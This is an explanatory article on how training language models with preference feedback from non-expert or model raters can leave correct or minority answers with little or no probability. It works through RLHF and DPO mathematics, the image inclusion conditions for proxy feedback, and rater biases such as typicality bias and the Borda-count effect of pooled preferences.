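# Output coverage gaps between models trained on proxy feedback and expert targets

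## Proxy feedback, expert targets and three ways an answer can be missing

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and the user reads one response sampled from that distribution. After training the model on web text, developers adjust the distribution using raters' judgements. Raters pick the better of two responses, and further training makes responses like the chosen ones more probable. The raters often know less about the subject than a specialist, and many are now language models. An output coverage gap arises when an answer that a specialist would give has no probability in the tuned model, or so little that nobody ever sees it.

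In a fictional example, a prompt describes one patient's symptoms. Before any of its answers are judged, a model names a common illness with probability 0.90, a second illness with probability 0.099 and a rare one with probability 0.001. A specialist who read the same description would know that the patient has the rare one. Real answers run to paragraphs, but three options are enough to show where an answer can go missing.

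### From a starting model to a preference-tuned one

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from rewards. A *policy* is a rule that turns each situation into a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, x, the action is the complete response, y, and π(y | x) is the probability of y given x. The policy's *support* for a prompt is the set of responses with a probability above zero.

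*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. The first is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers word by word, and so changes from a system that continues text into one that answers questions. The resulting model usually becomes the *reference policy*, written π_ref, from which all later tuning starts. The probabilities 0.90, 0.099 and 0.001 belong to a reference policy.

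Next come the comparisons. To turn raters' choices into a quantity that a computer can maximise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score r and makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. A response that scores 1 point higher than another wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88%. Only the differences between scores have meaning, because adding the same constant to every score leaves these percentages unchanged. A *reward model* is a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one such score per response. Developers fit it so that its scores make the raters' choices as likely as possible.

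In the last step, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, relied on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, according to Lambert, which is a small number given how much the comparisons influence the final model.

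### The objective and its solution

Maximising the reward alone would be a bad idea. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the policy with the highest expected reward puts all of its probability on the top-scoring response, even when the scores capture human preferences perfectly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the scores are also accurate only near the responses that the reward model learned from. An unconstrained policy can produce responses far from those.

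Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy. The usual measure of the move is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], with the sum over all responses y

The divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more probable a response is under the new policy than under the reference policy, taken over responses drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Swapping the policies can change the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. In the diagnosis example, a policy that always named the rare illness would have a divergence of log(1/0.001), about 6.9, from the reference policy.

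The training objective subtracts this penalty from the reward:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over the training prompts and over responses from π. β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so a larger β keeps π closer to it. Papers differ on this convention. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses the inverse, so a larger value weakens the penalty.

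The objective has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Each response's new probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by the total, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. If the reward model scores the second illness 1 point above the other two and β is 1, the probability of the second illness rises from 0.099 to 0.23 and that of the common one falls from 0.90 to 0.77. If β is 0.5, the second illness rises to 0.45 and the common one falls to 0.55. The reference probability always stays in the formula, which matters a great deal for rare answers.

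The formula describes the optimal policy, but actual training only approximates it because the number of steps and the size of the network are limited. Korbak and colleagues therefore distinguish between a wrong target and training that fails to reach the target. Either failure may cause a missing answer.

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimisation (DPO) from the same formula. Solving that formula for the reward gives a response's score as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its tuned probability to its reference probability, plus a term that is the same for every response to that prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. This leaves a loss function on pairs of responses that decreases as the policy raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's. DPO needs no separate reward model and no fresh responses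 during training. RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, but in practice they may produce different policies.

### Why the feedback comes from a proxy

This mathematics is the same whoever makes the comparisons. *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* (Zhu, de Souza and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with two doctors. Two patients in their twenties report a recurring morning headache. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers. An experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of something serious, and orders a blood test. Students' prescriptions are plentiful and experienced doctors' are scarce, so a model trained on both together will end up prescribing much as the students do.

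The experienced doctor's judgements define one reward, and the policy that solves the objective with that reward is the *expert target*. The students' judgements, the *proxy feedback*, define a different reward and hence a different optimum, the proxy policy. Zhu and colleagues use the same reference policy in both cases, so even the expert target, in this formal sense, still favours outputs that were likely under the reference policy.

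Experts' time limits how much feedback they can give. In *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), a study of medical diagnostic benchmarks, three clinical doctoral students needed around two minutes to analyse one question with two responses, which the researchers say made it hard to add more questions. At that rate, one comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would take 1,100 hours. Ordinary raters are easier to find than clinicians, but they are still expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for human preference data at about $500,000. Using a model as the rater is therefore appealing, and developers now build most of the popular datasets for DPO this way.

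A model's ratings can come fairly close to an expert's. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) compared a model judge with medical experts on whether open-ended exam answers were correct. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.649. The paper describes this as substantial agreement, but not as equivalent to expert judgement.

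A proxy differs from a noisy expert because its errors lean in a consistent direction. Noise is common in human feedback, and Korbak and colleagues list agreement rates between annotators of 68% and 72% in two early RLHF projects. If the errors are random, more data averages them out. Raters who pick the better response only 70% of the time still reveal which one is better, given enough votes. But if the raters have never heard of the rare illness and pick the common one over it 70% of the time, more votes strengthen the wrong ranking. Zhu and colleagues state that even with unlimited proxy data and a perfect model of the proxy's reward, training can at best reach the proxy policy.

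Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model ratings have low noise and high bias. This is a fair comparison of the two, but human raters can also be quite biased relative to an expert. For example, they tend to choose longer answers even when these contain less information. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports a subtler case, in which annotators reviewed points where their ratings differed from a model's. Those whose expertise fitted the topic less closely deferred to the model more often. The experiment had only ten questions in each group, and annotators in both groups kept their own judgement in a similar share of cases. According to the paper, the deference was reasonable because these annotators knew less, which may well be true, but errors that lean toward the model do not cancel out.

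The expert target is an idealisation too. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that experts who judged the safety of mental-health responses disagreed because they held different clinical philosophies, and argues that averaging their scores cannot resolve the disagreement. Such a field has several expert targets, so a missing answer may be a loss relative to one target but not another. The diagnosis example avoids this problem because the patient has one illness and the specialist knows which.

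### Three kinds of gap

A *support gap* exists when the model gives the expert's response a probability of exactly zero. Language models rarely have support gaps on their own. At each step, the network computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are always positive, so every token has a positive probability. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is positive too, unless a number is so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

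Strict zeros come mainly from the way people run the model afterwards, because many applications truncate the sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k likeliest tokens at each step, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If each illness were a single token, the first two would have a combined probability of 0.999. Nucleus sampling with p at 0.95, or even 0.99, would then discard the rare illness, and it would never appear however many samples were drawn. A hard filter does the same to whatever it blocks; Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never produce a curse word. Without truncation, the rare illness would again have a probability of 0.001, so it is worth checking the sampling settings before declaring an answer absent.

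At 0.001 the model still has a *practical gap*, meaning that the response has a positive probability but one too small for it to turn up in any realistic number of samples. For independent samples, the chance that a response with probability p appears at least once in n of them is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The rare illness has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100 samples, 63% in 1,000 and 95% in 3,000. Someone who asks once will almost certainly not see it. A researcher who draws 3,000 samples probably will, along with some 2,700 mentions of the common illness, and then still needs a way to tell which diagnosis is right. The realistic number of samples depends on the use, so there is no fixed probability at which a practical gap begins. *Coverage* is the general term for how much probability a policy gives to the responses that matter, and researchers often express it as the number of samples needed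 to see one. A response with a probability of one in a million needs about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of appearing.

A policy's image is the set of response distributions it produces across all prompts. Suppose the expert, given this patient, would put 0.95 on the rare illness, 0.04 on the common one and 0.01 on the second. There is an *image gap* if no prompt makes the proxy policy produce that distribution. If some other prompt does, perhaps a textbook case with the telltale sign spelled out, there is no image gap for this patient's distribution, even though the model still misdiagnoses the patient.

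A policy can also have an image gap without a support gap. For example, a policy might give all three illnesses a positive probability on every prompt but never give the rare one more than 0.30. It can produce every answer, but it cannot match the expert's 0.95 probability for the rare illness. Zhu and colleagues say *image inclusion* holds when every expert distribution lies in the proxy policy's image. It is one of four conditions under which they prove that proxy data reduces the need for expert data.

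A narrow range of answers does not prove that any of these gaps exists, since the purpose of the training is to remove wrong answers. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of it but should not assert it in half of its answers. In the diagnosis example, the 0.099 on the second illness and the 0.90 on the common one are both probability assigned to wrong answers. A policy that moved nearly all of that probability to the rare illness would be narrower than the reference policy and much better. Dierking and colleagues accept that narrowing is the intended effect, but warn that the same pressure also makes legitimate alternatives less likely where users reasonably disagree. Even then, a narrow default can be harmless. An assistant that knows nothing about the user may suggest a recipe with meat, as long as it can still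 suggest a different one when it learns that the user is vegan.

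## When proxy training can still reach the expert: the image inclusion condition

A model that learns only from student doctors will prescribe like a student doctor, however many judgements the students supply. Their judgements are still useful, because even a student who blames stress for a dangerous headache has understood the patient's description and knows what a sensible prescription looks like. Zhu and colleagues describe proxy data as having a true part, which brings the model closer to the expert, and a false part, which takes it further away. Nobody can tell the two parts apart without further information, so most earlier remedies, such as a stronger KL penalty or a correction for length, limit how much the model learns from the proxy data as a whole.

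A few expert judgements can supply that information. In Zhu and colleagues' setting, students and experienced doctors both compare pairs of responses. The prompts come from the same distribution and the responses from the same reference policy, so the two groups differ only in their rewards. The model learns from the students' comparisons first, and the doctors' comparisons then correct it. Their paper, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, gives conditions under which this order of training provably lowers the number of expert comparisons guaranteed to be enough.

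### What the conditions require of raters

The December 2024 preprint has four conditions. Below, π_expert(x) is the expert target's whole distribution over responses to a prompt x, and π_proxy(x) is the proxy policy's distribution.

A level set is a group of prompts that a policy treats identically. The *shared level sets* condition requires the two policies to have the same groups:

π_expert(x₁) = π_expert(x₂) if and only if π_proxy(x₁) = π_proxy(x₂)

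For example, each doctor should give the same response to "I have a morning headache" and "I have a headache as I wake up". The two doctors may prescribe different things to a group of patients, as long as they agree on who belongs to it. Zhu and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect this of a student doctor, whose basic training includes picking out the relevant details of a patient's query. They would not expect it of crowd workers with no medical background.

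This condition is more demanding than it looks. Suppose another patient has the same headaches in the afternoon, and the experienced doctor considers these harmless. If the student blames stress in both cases and prescribes the same painkillers, no later correction can separate the patients, because it is based only on the student's prescription. The student may be wrong about the morning headache but must still respond to it differently from the afternoon one. A student who doesn't know that the time of day matters will fail to do this, and such gaps in knowledge are fairly common among non-experts.

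*Image inclusion* rules out image gaps. With X as the set of all prompts:

π_expert(X) ⊆ π_proxy(X)

The student must be able to express any valid medical advice, even if they give it for the wrong symptoms. Zhu and colleagues find this plausible for a student doctor, but less plausible for a rater who lacks the core concepts behind such advice. The proxy must match the expert's whole distribution of answers, not only the most likely one.

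The *finite-dimensional encoding* condition assumes that D numbers are enough to specify each of the proxy's distributions, so that these occupy only a small part of the space of all distributions over responses. Without this assumption, an exact match would seem hopeless for real responses because the full space is so large. Its dimension grows like kˡ for a vocabulary of k tokens and responses of at most l tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of only ten tokens already give a dimension of about 10⁴⁷. Formally, a decoder φ maps each point of a bounded region V to a distribution. V is a shape with D + 1 corners, such as a line segment if D is 1 or a triangle if D is 2. φ must map different points to different distributions, and it may stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors. The condition concerns the subject matter more than the raters, because few strings of tokens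 are sentences and fewer still are medical advice.

The last condition, *Lipschitz continuity*, limits how differently the expert can treat prompts that the proxy treats almost alike. If the proxy's distributions for two prompts are a distance d apart, the expert's may be at most L · d apart, for some fixed number L. According to Zhu and colleagues, a student satisfies the condition by prescribing a dose close to the expert's, or by changing the dose about as much as the expert would once the patient improves. Zhu and colleagues do not think it is safe to assume that the condition holds for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, or for raters who might be adversarial.

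The distance between two distributions p and q is β times the largest value of |log(p(y)/q(y))| over all responses y. It depends on the ratio of probabilities, so rare responses count as much as common ones. For example, raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as raising it from 0.05 to 0.5.

### From four conditions to three

The slides that Zhu and colleagues prepared for ICML list only three conditions. Image inclusion and finite-dimensional encoding are still there, but one inequality replaces the other two:

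d(π_expert(x₁), π_expert(x₂)) ≤ L · d(π_proxy(x₁), π_proxy(x₂))

If the proxy produces the same distribution for both prompts, the right-hand side is zero, so the expert must too. The inequality therefore keeps the half of the shared level sets condition that the student with the two headache patients violates. It drops the other half, which requires the proxy to produce the same distribution for two prompts whenever the expert does.

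The preprint's proof never uses the dropped half, so the result still holds without it. Dropping it also admits more raters. Suppose a student prescribes one painkiller to PhD students and another to master's students, while the expert orders the same blood test for everyone. The student violates the preprint's condition but can satisfy the inequality. The extra distinction does no harm because a later correction can merge the two groups, but no correction can recover a distinction that the student failed to make.

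### A small adapter between proxy and expert

Under these conditions, the expert target is the proxy policy with one extra component in the middle. The main theorem in the preprint by Zhu and colleagues first writes the proxy policy as a chain of three functions:

prompt → encoder τ → linear map Θ → decoder φ → distribution over responses

The encoder turns the prompt into D + 1 weights, none of them negative, that add up to one. The set of all such lists of weights is a simplex. The linear map mixes the corners of V in those proportions, which gives a point in V, and the decoder turns the point into a distribution. The expert target uses the same three functions and adds an adapter, which converts one list of D + 1 weights into another:

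prompt → encoder τ → adapter → linear map Θ → decoder φ → distribution over responses

The student's distribution for the morning headache corresponds to a single point in V, because the decoder never gives two points the same distribution. The expert gives every patient at that point the same distribution. By image inclusion, the student produces this expert distribution for some other prompt, so it also has a point in V. An adapter therefore exists that maps the student's point to the expert's. Here it changes the advice from "stress, take painkillers" to "possibly serious, order a blood test", which the student already tells some other patient. Lipschitz continuity ensures that the adapter is smooth enough to learn from limited data.

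The theorem also shows that an adapter exists for every valid way of splitting the proxy policy into these three functions, so developers can use whichever valid split their training produces.

Training has two stages, both using the DPO loss. The first trains the encoder, linear map and decoder on the plentiful proxy comparisons. The second freezes all three, inserts the adapter and trains only the adapter on the expert comparisons. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that learning from both datasets at once might be more efficient, but they separate the stages to count how many expert comparisons the adapter needs.

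An ordinary language model has no point at which D + 1 numbers determine the entire distribution over responses, because each new token depends on the model's internal representations of all the earlier ones. A developer would have to add such a bottleneck and make it large enough to represent every distinction the expert makes.

### How many expert comparisons the adapter saves

The saving comes from the smaller dimension. Let ε be the error that a developer will tolerate, measured as the difference between the average loss on the expert sample and the average loss on all possible expert comparisons. Apart from a logarithmic factor and a small term for the permitted chance of failure, the sample sizes that Zhu and colleagues derive are:

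with proxy data: (D/ε²) · (96K√D/ε)^D

without proxy data: (D′/ε²) · (48KE√D′/ε)^D′

K combines the constants that describe how smooth the functions are, and E is another factor, much larger than 1. D′ is the dimension of a general-purpose embedding, a list of numbers that represents a prompt. Zhu and colleagues give an intermediate layer of CLIP, a model that relates images to text, as an example source of such an embedding. They assume that D′ is much larger than D.

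The dimension appears in the exponent because the expert data must determine the output everywhere in the input space. Suppose we divide that space into small cells and learn what to do in each one. With 100 cells per side, a line has 100 cells, a square has 10,000, and a ten-dimensional cube has 10²⁰. Proxy data helps because the expert comparisons then only have to cover the cells of the adapter's simplex, rather than those of the whole embedding space.

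The formula shows how the number of expert comparisons required grows with dimension, but it is too loose to set a budget. In the easiest case, the task is to learn a smooth curve on a line segment, with D and all the smoothness constants equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.1, about a seventh of the loss from guessing at random. Including the logarithm, the bound is then about 660,000 comparisons, more than anyone would need in practice, and this still leaves out a constant that grows with the square of the largest permitted reward. At two minutes each, the comparisons would take 22,000 hours of experts' time, 20 times as long as one comparison for each of InstructGPT's prompts.

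Both formulas also give upper bounds on the number of comparisons needed. The preprint proves that proxy data improves this guarantee, but it does not prove that learning without proxy data requires as many comparisons as its formula allows. The actual saving could be much smaller than the formulas suggest, particularly because the learner without proxy data starts from a fixed embedding and knows only that the expert's policy is smooth. A developer with few expert comparisons would more likely start from a capable pretrained model and adjust a small number of its parameters, and the theorems do not compare the adapter with that approach.

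### An expert outside the proxy's image

A small example shows what happens when image inclusion fails. There are three possible answers, the reference policy gives each the same probability, and β is 1. The rewards then serve as *logits*, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. The expert's logits are (5s, 0, 0), where s lies between 0 and 1 and measures how clearly the prompt points to the first answer. The proxy divides the expert's logits by 5, which gives (s, 0, 0).

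| s | Expert's probability for the first answer | Proxy's probability for the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.2 | 57.6% | 37.9% |
| 0.5 | 85.9% | 45.2% |
| 1 | 98.7% | 57.6% |

This proxy is about as benign as a proxy can be. It never ranks the answers in the wrong order and differs from the expert only in having weaker preferences. At s = 1, the expert prefers the first answer to the second in 99.3% of comparisons, and the proxy does so in 73.1%.

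The proxy never gives the first answer a probability above 57.6% on any prompt, but the expert does whenever s is above 0.2. If s is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, 80% of prompts have an image gap. None has a support gap, because both policies give all three answers a positive probability. The proxy gives the two wrong answers too much probability. At s = 1, each gets 21.2% from the proxy and 0.7% from the expert. Despite the image gap, a user could still find the right answer by asking the proxy the same question many times and taking the most common answer.

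It does defeat the two-stage algorithm. The proxy data cover only the distributions for logits (v, 0, 0) with v between 0 and 1. Suppose the decoder accepts values of v up to 5. One decoder that fits the proxy data perfectly has logits (v, 0, 0) all the way to v = 5. Another has the same logits up to v = 1 but (1, v − 1, 0) after that, which raises the second answer instead of the first. The two agree on every distribution that the proxy produces, so no amount of proxy data can determine which one is right.

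The second stage then freezes whichever decoder the training found. If it is the one that continues, an adapter that multiplies s by 5 reproduces the expert exactly, but if it is the one that turns, no adapter can raise the first answer above 57.6%. More expert comparisons will make the adapter's estimate more precise, but at s = 1 the model will stay at least 41 percentage points below the expert however many are used. Retraining the decoder on expert data could close the gap, but the expert data would then have to determine more than the adapter, and the guarantee with the small exponent would no longer apply.

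The gap vanishes if s has no upper limit. The proxy then reaches 98.7% at s = 5, and both policies can bring the first answer as close to 100% as the prompt warrants. The gap therefore depends on whether some cases are so clear that even a hesitant proxy is confident about them. This suggests that anyone who collects proxy data should include textbook cases that students will get right with confidence, even though those cases seem the least worth paying for.

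### The toy experiment

The preprint has no experiments, but the ICML slides by Zhu and colleagues add a toy experiment that closely resembles the example above. Each prompt is a list of five numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, and there are three possible answers. The expert's policy reduces the five numbers to a single number and turns that number into probabilities for the three answers, so D is 1. The proxy divides the expert's log-probabilities by a temperature of 5 and rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

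According to the slides, this proxy satisfies all three conditions. The Lipschitz inequality holds because the proxy's log-odds are always one fifth of the expert's, so prompts that are close together for the proxy cannot be very far apart for the expert. Image inclusion depends on the form of the expert's logits. It holds for logits (5s, 0, 0) with unlimited s, because the proxy matches the expert's distribution for any prompt at another prompt where s is five times as large. It fails if the expert also has a slight, constant preference for the second answer over the third, with logits (5s, 1, 0). The proxy's logits are then (s, 0.2, 0). The expert's log-odds between the second and third answers are always 1 and the proxy's are always 0.2, so the two policies never produce the same distribution, and every prompt has an image gap.

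Unlimited prompts are also of limited help when the dataset is finite. Suppose s follows a standard normal distribution and the expert's logits are again (5s, 0, 0). About 16% of prompts have s above 1. To train the decoder on the distributions that the expert produces for these prompts, the proxy data must contain prompts with s above 5, which make up about one in 3.5 million. Image inclusion therefore holds in theory, because such prompts have positive probability, but it fails in any proxy dataset of ordinary size.

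Image inclusion here also conflicts with the sample bounds, which assume a cap on the size of the rewards. If the expert's log-odds cannot exceed some maximum, the proxy's cannot exceed a fifth of it, and the expert's most confident distributions again lie outside the proxy's image. In the example with logits (5s, 0, 0), the proxy cannot both satisfy image inclusion and respect the cap. The experiment is therefore best understood as an illustration of the adapter. It is weak evidence about real raters because Zhu and colleagues constructed the proxy from the expert by a known formula.

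Neither the preprint nor the slides reports a test on a large language model. The conference website's summary for general readers presents the conditions as a guide to collecting and using feedback, and they can serve as one without an experiment. It is still an open question whether a language model with such an adapter would need less expert data than one with ordinary fine-tuning.

### How far the conditions reach

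The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a failure of image inclusion removes one guarantee without making the proxy data useless. In the example with s between 0 and 1, image inclusion fails for most prompts, yet multiplying the proxy's logits by 5 (equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.2) recovers the expert exactly. The multiplier is the only unknown in this correction, and a developer could estimate it from a modest set of expert comparisons. The theorem does not cover the correction because the correction acts after the decoder, while the adapter acts before it.

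The conditions are also hard to check. Checking image inclusion directly would require the expert's distribution for every prompt, and a developer who had that would not need a proxy. A developer can check the raters' background instead, and Zhu and colleagues mostly argue on that basis, asking what expertise raters and experts need to share.

The theory also does not help with answers that the reference policy cannot produce. Both the expert target and the proxy policy multiply the same reference probabilities by exp(reward/β). This factor is positive for any finite reward, so the two policies have the same support. If the reference policy gives an answer zero probability, the formal expert target does too, even if every real expert would give that answer. Image inclusion can therefore hold even when the model cannot give the answer a real expert would give.

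In practice, training may not keep the rewards finite. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the rewards implied by a DPO-trained policy often grow toward infinity, and that the probabilities of even the preferred responses sometimes go to zero. Both stages of the algorithm use the DPO loss, so either could end up far from the optimum the theorems describe.

The most consequential assumption is probably that the first stage succeeds completely. The sample bounds treat the encoder, linear map and decoder as exactly right, which Zhu and colleagues consider a reasonable approximation when the proxy dataset is much larger than the expert one. But these frozen components could be wrong even with unlimited proxy data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* (2025) analyses DPO for networks that, like all real ones, cannot represent every possible policy. For such networks, DPO finds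 the closest reward function they can represent, and what counts as closest depends on how developers collected the comparisons. The errors would therefore depend on which pairs of responses the raters saw.

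## How rater comparisons lose rare and minority answers

Raters usually compare responses from the model that developers are about to tune, or from similar models. A good answer can be lost at this stage, before optimisation begins, because it is missing from the responses, because raters fail to recognise that it is good, or because the raters who want it are outnumbered.

### Candidates that look alike

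Of 10,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy in the diagnosis example, about 8,200 name the same illness twice, so judging them gives no information about which diagnosis is better. About 1,780 compare the common illness with the second one. The rare illness, which is the correct diagnosis, has a probability of 0.001 and appears in about 20 pairs, so a specialist who judged all 10,000 would vote on it only about 20 times.

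Comparisons lose minority preferences in the same way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, raters who would have chosen it have to pick between secular ones, so their choices carry no information about this preference.

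To find out how alike the candidate responses are, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant chose between responses to everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice. The researchers had selected most of these responses to differ on two dimensions from the World Values Survey: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus survival, meaning economic and physical security. People in every country varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their average scores fell almost entirely in the region of secular and self-expression values, which contained only 41% of the human scores.

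Raters typically choose from at most four candidates. On average, 15% of sets of four independent samples contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of each token more random, did not reliably help. Asking one model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised the two figures to 60% and 53%, although the request did not mention tradition or survival. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response in a set makes another of the same kind less likely.

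They then tested whether the candidate responses affect what a model can learn. Using prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, they had GPT-4o pick whichever response better expressed a target value, such as tradition. Models fine-tuned on independent samples beat the original models only about half the time, even when the samples came from 21 different models. Models fine-tuned on negatively correlated samples from a single model won around 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o applied the same target value to every set of candidates, so the difference must come from the candidates. The researchers then used the method for Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people.

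The method works because the models have already learned about the values they seldom express. Asking for four different diagnoses might likewise bring up the rare illness, but only if the model associates it with these symptoms. The raters would still have to recognise that it is right.

### Correct answers that raters do not recognise

Suppose the rare illness does appear, and raters who have never heard of it prefer the common one 90% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning:

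gap = ln(0.9/0.1) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The common illness scores 2.2 points higher than the correct diagnosis. More varied candidates would only give the reward model more evidence for the wrong ranking.

Raters may also mark down an answer simply because it is unusual. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and link it to findings in psychology that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust text that is easy to process. They model the reward as

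r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x) + a term that depends only on the prompt

Here r_true is the response's true quality, and α measures how much raters favor a response for being probable under a model without preference tuning.

The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The analysis covered 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. A logistic regression used the difference in average log-probability per token to predict which response was rated more helpful. The coefficient on this difference, α, was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. As the difference goes from one standard deviation below zero to one above, the chance that the more typical response is rated more helpful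 rises by 17 to 19 percentage points. A regression on all 28,283 pairs that adjusted for correctness gave slightly lower values, 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but the α of 0.57 is easy to misuse because the regression uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. Two 200-token responses that differ by 0.6 per token differ by 120 in total, so the formula would give a reward gap of 68, while the regression implies 0.34. The result is therefore much stronger evidence for the direction of the bias than for the size the formula would give.

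Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful than a confusing one, so some of α could reflect real merit. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. In the second check in *Verbalized Sampling*, which covered four preference datasets and five models without preference tuning, the preferred response was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs. This check separates probability from quality even less well, because it did not match responses on correctness.

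The evidence that typicality bias removes rare diagnoses is indirect. The name of an illness takes up only a few tokens in a long reply, so an average over all the tokens mostly measures how conventional the rest of the text is. Typicality bias explains lost variety in jokes and stories more convincingly than it explains missing diagnoses, where lack of knowledge probably matters more.

Replacing human raters with a model does not remove the problem. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "familiar knowledge bias", in which model judges favour commonly known facts or idioms over a response that fits the instruction precisely. A judge with this bias could prefer an answer that names a common illness even when a detail in the prompt rules that illness out.

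### One score for raters who disagree

Raters can also disagree without anyone being wrong. If 60% prefer response A and 40% prefer B, the fitted score gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 in favour of A. The gap would be the same if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose A six times out of ten, so a single score cannot distinguish divided raters from indifferent ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying how preferences vary among raters requires rankings of at least three responses, not just pairwise choices. The small gap matters because optimisation can turn a slight majority into a strong preference, as Dierking and colleagues note.

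*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is one example. In the paper's illustration, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less.

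Suppose 80% of the students lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average, but it loses 80% of comparisons and scores 1.39 lower than leaving it out. Comparisons show which response each student prefers but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even an unlimited number of them. Some algorithms can recover it in some cases, for example when hidden context adds the same kind of independent random noise to every answer.

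The reward model instead learns a ranking by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a reward model that can represent any scores. Suppose 60% of raters eat meat and rank three dinner suggestions as steak, curry, salad. The other 40% are vegetarians and rank them as curry, salad, steak.

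| Suggestion | Wins against steak | Wins against curry | Wins against salad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Curry | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Steak beats each alternative head to head, but curry, a compromise that everyone can eat, has the highest Borda count. The fitted Bradley-Terry model scores curry 0.31 higher than steak, so it predicts that curry wins 58% of comparisons between the two, when curry actually wins 40%. Pooling can therefore produce a ranking that contradicts most raters' direct choices, so it does not always favour the majority.

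Other assumptions lead to other voting rules. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF follows pairwise majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. Steak would then win, but majorities can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no set of scores can match all three results. The paper cites another proof that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows.

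Hidden context can also be the instructions that raters follow. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 3.7% of prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both sets of labels.

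### What the MaxMin-RLHF theorem rules out

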